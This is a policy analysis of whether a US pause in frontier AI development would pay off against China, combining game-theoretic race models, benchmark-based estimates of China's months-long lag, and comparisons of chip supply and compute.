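Later work finds information less dangerous. In the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), states that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory. The 2013 model's race is as decisive as possible because the highest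 score always wins, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

They also point out that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. If Qian is right that Washington keeps exaggerating China's strengths, America may be taking more risk than the true state of the race justifies.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state can, in every period, deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up, and a pause that lets it catch up makes the world more dangerous. If the two sides are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to try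 to win, and the shared risk falls once it draws level.

A larger lead would reduce the danger if it made China give up, but could increase it if it left China frustrated and still in contention. Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety techniques can raise the total risk, because they tempt states to deploy more dangerous versions than they otherwise would. Past a certain level of safety, though, further improvements reduce the risk.

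### A break-even calculation

A short calculation shows what a leader must believe for a unilateral pause to be worthwhile. All the numbers are illustrative. Score a good outcome under one's own side as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a rival's safe victory as v. (In the first section v stood for a change in the probability of that victory, and here it stands for the victory's value.) Suppose that a leader who races comes first 90% of the time and that whoever wins has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. With v = 0.3, racing is worth

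0.9 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.651.

A pause cuts the leader's own risk to 10%. But the rival now comes first with probability w, and it still carries a 30% risk. The pause is worth

(1 − w) × 0.9 + w × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.69w.

Pausing is better if w is below about 0.36, so the leader could let the rival's chance of winning rise from 10% to about 36%. With v = 0.7, the limit on w rises to about 0.54. On these numbers, pausing is better for someone who values both victories equally (v = 1), however likely the rival is to win.

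The limits move a good deal when the other assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable w if v = 0.3 | Highest acceptable w if v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| The pause cuts the leader's risk only to 25% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| The rival's risk is 60% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk for either side, and pausing cuts the leader's to 2% | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The result depends most on how much the pause reduces the risk. If the pause only cuts it from 30% to 25%, the highest acceptable w falls by about half. People who think racing is already fairly safe should therefore be reluctant to pause, even if they would not much mind a Chinese victory. The rival's carelessness matters more when v is high, because there is more to lose if the rival wins but fails to make AI safe.

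Every input is disputed. The value of w depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast China moves during it, which projections of the lead try to estimate. The value of v and the rival's own risk depend on China's aims and safety practices. In Katzke and Futerman's account, a security-minded state would rate Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, which means v = 0. They also quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind.

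Experts also disagree about the chance of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 15% for a state that races. The paper cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as extinction or permanent loss of control, though median forecasts of extinction itself are often about 5%. An opinion survey is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built, and weaker still about how much a pause of some months would lower the risk.

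A state can also race even though it knows racing is dangerous. In Katzke and Futerman's example, America estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If America considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the choice.

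### Four strategic situations

Roussel and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to both states at once. Each chooses to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win later but is less likely to. C is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of a safe victory, so C = 2 means the harm is twice the benefit. The other inputs are the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the result of the race is.

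For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races, as in the stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Both thresholds fall if the loser keeps a share of the benefits. They drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7. More uncertainty about who would win also makes a pause more feasible, because neither side can count on winning if it races.

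A fourth situation appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does better by pausing even if the rival races, and the rival does better by racing even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it is close to what opponents of a pause predict. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but it still pauses because it fears a catastrophe more than a lower chance of winning. So even if China exploited a pause, the pause could still be in America's interest.

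This paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. The paper argues that states increasingly perceive C as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and international safety summits. Most of that evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures how Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would weigh a catastrophe against a victory. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to be worth the risk.

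### Slowing down as a continuous choice

Real developers can slow down by degrees and change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. They say their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while neither firm's technology has gone beyond what that knowledge covers. Once one firm goes further, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

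If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects. If it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race at full speed, because a leader gains by slowing at least briefly even if its rival does not. Suppose that safety knowledge moves at half of full speed and that a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. The boundaries between the three cases are then 0.5 and 1 on Fudenberg and Koh's danger scale.

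In their worked case at 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, while a leader that never slows earns 0.3448. The slowdown reduces profit by only about 1.5%, but that is enough for a self-interested firm to refuse. If the rival would also slow down once it drew level, the same pause would earn more than never slowing. Most supporters of the rival-state objection would accept this point about unilateral restraint, and it doesn't weaken the case for mutual restraint.

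Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. A firm may also continue past the safe limit before it stops, and its existing technology stays dangerous during the pause until safety knowledge catches up. Very late pauses are therefore less useful than the break-even calculation would imply.

### Making restraint conditional

Verification lets a state replace "we will pause" with "we will pause as long as you do". In a stag hunt, the state needs only enough confidence that the other side is complying. If China pauses with probability p, then by Katzke and Futerman's scores pausing is worth 10p to America and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so pausing is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, America would need to be 50%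 confident, so the standard inspectors must meet depends on how bad both sides think a race would be.

Checking compliance doesn't have to reveal the information about capabilities that was dangerous in *Racing to the precipice*. An inspector can confirm that a data centre isn't training a large model without disclosing how good the country's best model is.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race even if it were certain that the other had paused, so each needs a reason to expect a penalty for racing. The simplest penalty is that the other side starts racing again. Over ten rounds of the first table above, two states that always pause collect 30 each. A state that cheats gets 5 in each round before the other notices and 1 in each round afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than five rounds. But the threat doesn't work if a few months of hidden racing are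 enough to win for good. Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty rest on that possibility.

Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a firm's rival can see its advances only after a delay, so the firm can build a bigger lead before the rival responds. When the danger is moderate, firms keep pacing only if this delay is below a certain limit. When the danger is high enough, they keep pacing however long the delay is, because a secret lead isn't worth the risk of disaster.

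Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if everyone else paused too, and Amodei added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with that exchange and ask what such coordination would require. In their model, a firm that stops can't restart. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, because the first to stop falls behind while its rival carries on unaware. If they learn quickly, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

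Trust matters as well as speed. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust they may either stop at once or never stop, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate trust, because each side loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Agreeing on a date for both sides to stop might avoid this problem.

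Verification can also support an exchange, such as the pact described in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing under some conditions, but if technological supremacy is very valuable, it prevents a race only for certain sizes of lead. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar bargain, offering China a share of the benefits once America is clearly winning, but by then China would have little left to withhold.

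### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't rely on its rivals' promises might use threats to restrain them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt, who had opposed the six-month pause in 2023, was now describing a way rivals might restrain each other.

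The threat lowers the payoff to racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint was worth 3. If sabotage succeeds with probability q and leaves the racing state with 0, racing alone is worth 5(1 − q), which is less than 3 when q is above 40%. A fairly unreliable threat could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The threat could also protect a state that pauses alone. In the break-even calculation with v = 0.3, a pause that gives the rival a 50% chance of coming first is a mistake. If the pausing state could stop the rival's project 40% of the time, the rival's chance would fall to 30%, and the pause would be worthwhile.

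Both calculations leave out the harm war would do. A threat of sabotage deters only if the other side believes it, and the saboteur must prefer attacking and facing the consequences to losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think a state might well make that choice. If superintelligence would permanently remove its nuclear deterrent, a limited strike by hacking or conventional weapons could look like the smaller risk, especially if the state expected the conflict to stay limited. They present this as a danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the danger will keep states from racing.

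The benefit of sabotage is hard to get without the danger. Sabotage must come before the system is finished, so each state needs to judge how close the other is to finishing, and a false alarm could start a war. A rival might also spread its computing across many hidden sites, which would make sabotage less likely to succeed and an agreement harder to verify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Making sabotage a normal part of AI policy would probably increase that risk.

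### States as players

The models treat a state as one rational player, but governments contain many people with different aims. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete on a four-year election cycle, which can reward short-term choices that harm the country in the long run. A president might refuse a pause he privately thought wise because he would be blamed for losing ground. Their model also ends when the first state builds superintelligence. The loser might still go on to build an uncontrolled system, which makes a safe victory less final than its score of 1 implies. A third capable state would probably also make restraint harder.

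People don't always follow the calculations either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately but accumulated risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices came partly from early habit, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as from the player's tolerance for risk. This suggests that a government could race even when, by its own estimates, pausing was better. But the participants weren't heads of state, and each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas a failure of superintelligence would harm both sides.

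Researchers at RAND have used both kinds of game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon name the pessimistic one in their title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Mathematics can't decide between them, because the result follows from the scores the modeller assigns to each outcome at the start.

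Most of these models also give both sides the same beliefs. If American leaders saw a stag hunt but Chinese leaders saw a prisoner's dilemma, China would race whatever America did, and America would race too because it expected this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, China's behaviour while America is racing may be a poor guide to what it would do if America offered to stop.

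## Benchmark measurements of China's lag

China can overtake the United States during a pause only if it starts close enough behind. Estimates of China's lag come almost entirely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. To calculate the lag in months, an analyst combines each model's results into one score, then finds how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

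### From scores to months

The simplest way to combine results is a weighted average, but then somebody has to choose the weights, and the average ignores how hard each test is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use item response theory instead, a method that psychologists developed for exams. In the version that CAISI (2026) uses, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

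1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A statistical fit estimates the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. Epoch estimates difficulty for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and its Capabilities Index puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released by then and counts the time since the leading American model last scored the same or worse. It treats scores within one point as equal. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 calls this kind of lag the backward-looking gap, as distinct from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

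During a pause, the forward-looking gap matters more because it is how long the paused leader stays ahead. For example, a rival moving at half the leader's former pace would need 14 months to close a seven-month backward-looking gap.

Past releases show how long Chinese models have taken to catch up with American ones, a gap that usually has to be forecast for newer models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it on Epoch's index until May 2024, 14 months later. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and no Chinese model had surpassed it eight months later. CAISI estimates that a Chinese model matched GPT-5 after about eight months. American labs were racing to release new models throughout these periods, and Chinese labs might have caught up more slowly without those models to learn from.

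### General ability

Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. When the data end in December 2025, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 147 in April, so the lag was about eight months, slightly above the average.

These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, another leading Chinese model of that month, runs from 141 to 147. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so this six-point interval covers more than five months of progress.

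For 2026, Epoch's measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models is a close substitute for a measure of China's lag, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap since January at four months, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. Under a stricter definition of catching up, they estimate six months.

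The gap was eight points, which is seven months of progress at 14 points a year, whereas the calendar method gives four months. The two estimates differ because the frontier rises in jumps. When a leader releases a model eight points better than its last, a follower that had been level is immediately eight points behind, but its lag in months starts from zero that day. The calendar method therefore gives a smaller lag just after a big American release.

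Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, got a similar result with a different method. It used data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

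CAISI found a larger gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek's.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's results show a widening gap while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The suspicion is reasonable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.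 Its estimate of an eight-month lag is also close to the lag that Epoch's data gave for December.

### Cyber tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in hacking skills, which matter more to the military argument than the skills most benchmarks test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared closed models with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). The two performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

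The range reflects two kinds of test. The open models were four to five months behind on narrow tasks, as The Decoder reported, and about seven months behind in simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The simulated networks are closer to what a real attacker does, so the seven-month figure is probably the better guide to military use.

Other cyber estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found open models 5.7 months behind in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In autumn 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on a cyber version of Epoch's index, 6-7 months behind. Barry's figure shows no sign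 that the narrowing AISI saw continued after July.

### The claims of parity

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the release wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6, and o1, which scored 142.7. R1 came out about four months after o1-mini and one month after o1, so interpolating between their scores gives a lag of about three months.

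The American lead soon grew again. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 was only about as good as o1, and OpenAI had released o3 in the meantime. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models that September and found them behind American models in performance, cost and security. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese lab could get within a few months of the frontier, but not that it could stay that close.

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The model scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and came first on a ranking of web-page coding, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the heading of his account of K3 in *Import AI 465* (2026) that China was shortening the gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued in a report titled "China has caught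 up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

The claim was nearly right on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, which put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. When scaling01 instead fitted smooth trend lines to both countries' models, the lag was 2.9 months, close to the Asia Society's estimate of two to three months.

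But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 was especially good at them. The blogger scaling01 used the first results from harder tests to estimate K3's score on Epoch's index at 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 by the trend lines. The estimate was not Epoch's own and rested on few tests. One was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

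Later evidence supported the larger estimates of the lag. The Decoder reported that, in joint testing by AISI and CAISI, K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks and could not complete the hardest steps of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from four American companies, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

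K3 also shows how much the two kinds of gap can differ. In July, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners on 7 April. The trends of the two fastest Chinese labs gave forward-looking gaps of 8.6 and 8.8 months, and the trend of Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. Zhipu's founder, Tang, was more optimistic, telling Elon Musk in June that China would match Fable 5 in 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so his forecast still allowed for a gap of up to about six and a half months.

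Bloomberg Intelligence reports the smallest gaps, measured as a percentage of the top score on the LiveBench benchmark. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* put it at 3% in October, after DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

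A 3% gap in score can still mean a lag of many months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, because both came close to full marks, but CAISI still placed it eight months behind overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was only sixth on LiveBench, with several American models between it and first place. The fall in the gap from 15% to 3% probably reflects Chinese progress, but some of it may be because the test has become too easy to separate the best models.

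Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which publishes the annual AI Index, has also reported that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year, according to The Korea Times. According to the same article, the United States is still ahead in model capabilities. Both can be true if the lead is small and shrinking, but neither statement gives the lead in months.

### Distortions in both directions

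Most of these estimates date a model from its public release, which can come long after its developer starts using it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but no model of about the same ability was public until Fable 5, three and a half months later. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from that spring, puts the lag at under two months for public models, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Including Mythos raises its estimate to about six months.

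That correction rests on a guess that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but American labs seem to test more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the true gap. The private lead matters more for a pause in training, because a developer that stops training still has its unreleased models.

Chinese models also look better on the tests their developers choose. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them never published, put it level with one about eight months old. DeepSeek may have trained the model to do well on well-known tests, or may only have reported the tests on which it did well. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose for K3 likewise included no cyber tests and no serious mathematics.

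CAISI's scores for the two models show how much the gap varies between fields:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 46% | 79% |
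| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The gap is small on well-known tests where both models score near the maximum, and large on harder or unpublished tests. K3's low score on FrontierMath suggests that it would also fall behind on harder problems in mathematics, where the two models are now nearly tied. However, K3 matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. This skill speeds up AI research, so China's lag could be smaller in some of the work that contributes to AI self-improvement than it is overall.

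Release dates add noise, because the measured gap is smaller just after a big Chinese release than just before one. Between releases, China's lag grows by a day every day that its best model remains below the leader's older scores, and then it falls suddenly. K3 ranked six places lower in September than in July, although the model had not changed.

The tests also change. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, points out that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024 on the benchmarks of the day. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model in September, and reasoning models required new benchmarks, on which the gap reopened. So a follower can catch up on an old test just as the leader moves on to abilities that the test does not measure.

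### The lag in late 2026

The Artificial Analysis index has changed too. On 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the leader. The company then moved to a new version with different tests early that month, and changed its method again in the autumn. By 27 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

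The increase to 18 points came partly from new American models and partly from added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. The gap is hard to convert into months. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* gives Opus 5, a model from July, 51 points on the September version. If that score still held in November, K3.1 Pro would be more than four months behind, but the method later changed, which makes the comparison doubtful.

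Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a guess about what will happen if Chinese labs lose access to chips and to American models' outputs, not a measurement. The article also presents Epoch's gap of six to seven months as a gap in overall intelligence, although Epoch measured only cyber skills.

| Estimate | Date | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American, general ability | 7 on average (4–14) |
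| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | April 2026 | Open and closed, cyber | 5.7 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American, five fields | 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open and closed, general ability | 4 (6 by a stricter definition) |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed, cyber | 4–7 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | 1.2–1.6 (2.9 by trend) |
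| scaling01, estimate of Epoch's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | 4.4–5.3 (6.1 by trend) |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open and closed, length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed, cyber | 6–7 |

Most of this evidence fits a lag of about five to eight months between public models in late 2026. The true figure could be a month or two outside that range, since no index with an unchanged method has compared the two countries' general ability since the summer. The lag may be close to zero in web coding and is probably above the middle of the range in hard mathematics. Counting models that American labs have not released might add one to three months, for a total of six to 11 months, close to Amodei's figure of six to 12.

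The lag peaked at 14 months in 2024 and had fallen to about three by the time R1 appeared in January 2025. It had risen to about eight months by the end of 2025, and was between one and a half and six when K3 appeared, depending on the index. American releases in the autumn have probably widened it again. If China kept advancing at America's pre-pause pace, a six-month pause starting from a lag of five to eight months would end between a Chinese lead of one month and an American lead of two.

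## Chips and computing power

China would start an American pause behind, and its supply of chips would limit how fast it could advance. A lab short of chips has to divide them between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted in Hindustan Times, cites unnamed insiders who said that in November 2026 DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving chips to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. If AI takes over more of the research, chips will also limit how many AI systems a country can use to do it.

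A shortage of chips has not kept Chinese labs very far behind. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that they should be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, but the actual gap is smaller, partly because they copy. Chips would have the most effect on r, the rival's speed during a pause, once the rival had nothing new to copy.

### Counting the chips

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. This measure ignores software, so it makes Chinese chips look better than they are. It also ignores memory and therefore undervalues chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China with slow arithmetic but fast memory. The fast memory makes the H20 well suited to running models.

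Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers had bought. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a count based on customs records, in which 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and arrives at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch had counted worldwide.

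| Source of China's compute (ChinaTalk) | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The same figures roughly match the lower shares. Legal purchases and Huawei's chips alone come to about 6% of the world total, and all chips inside China come to about 9%. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how many chips China would need to train and run its models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of its estimate only to within an order of magnitude. Data on large Chinese computing clusters do not narrow the range much, because the Federal Reserve (2026) treats those data as lower bounds.

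Epoch estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16, which fits better with the narrower estimate of China's share, 5%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had 75% of advanced chips in 2024 and China had 15%, a ratio of five.

Chip production is much more lopsided. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Nvidia would produce about as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei does in a year. Shipments of Google's own chips added the equivalent of another 2 million H100s to the American total in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

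David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced compute as the United States in 2026. In all these comparisons, American production means chips that American companies design, though factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than ChinaTalk's figure for the whole world stock, so China's share will fall unless it obtains many more foreign chips.

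### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 on paper, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That lag of about four years is far longer than China's lag in AI models.

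The gap between Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones is smaller per dollar. If the version of the 950 with the faster memory sells for $20,000, as Epoch assumes, Nvidia's chips provide about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating answers, so Chinese chips are less of a handicap in running models than in training them.

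Export controls keep SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. SMIC therefore fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC does on the chips it makes for Nvidia. SMIC also wastes more silicon on defective chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that under 50% of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

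In 2026, though, memory supply limits Huawei's chip production more than SMIC's manufacturing does. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies, and China has only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use slower memory, about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

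Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and a system of 8,192 is due in late 2026. In systems that large, data travelling between distant chips can be delayed on shared links, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show how severe the delays are. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand.

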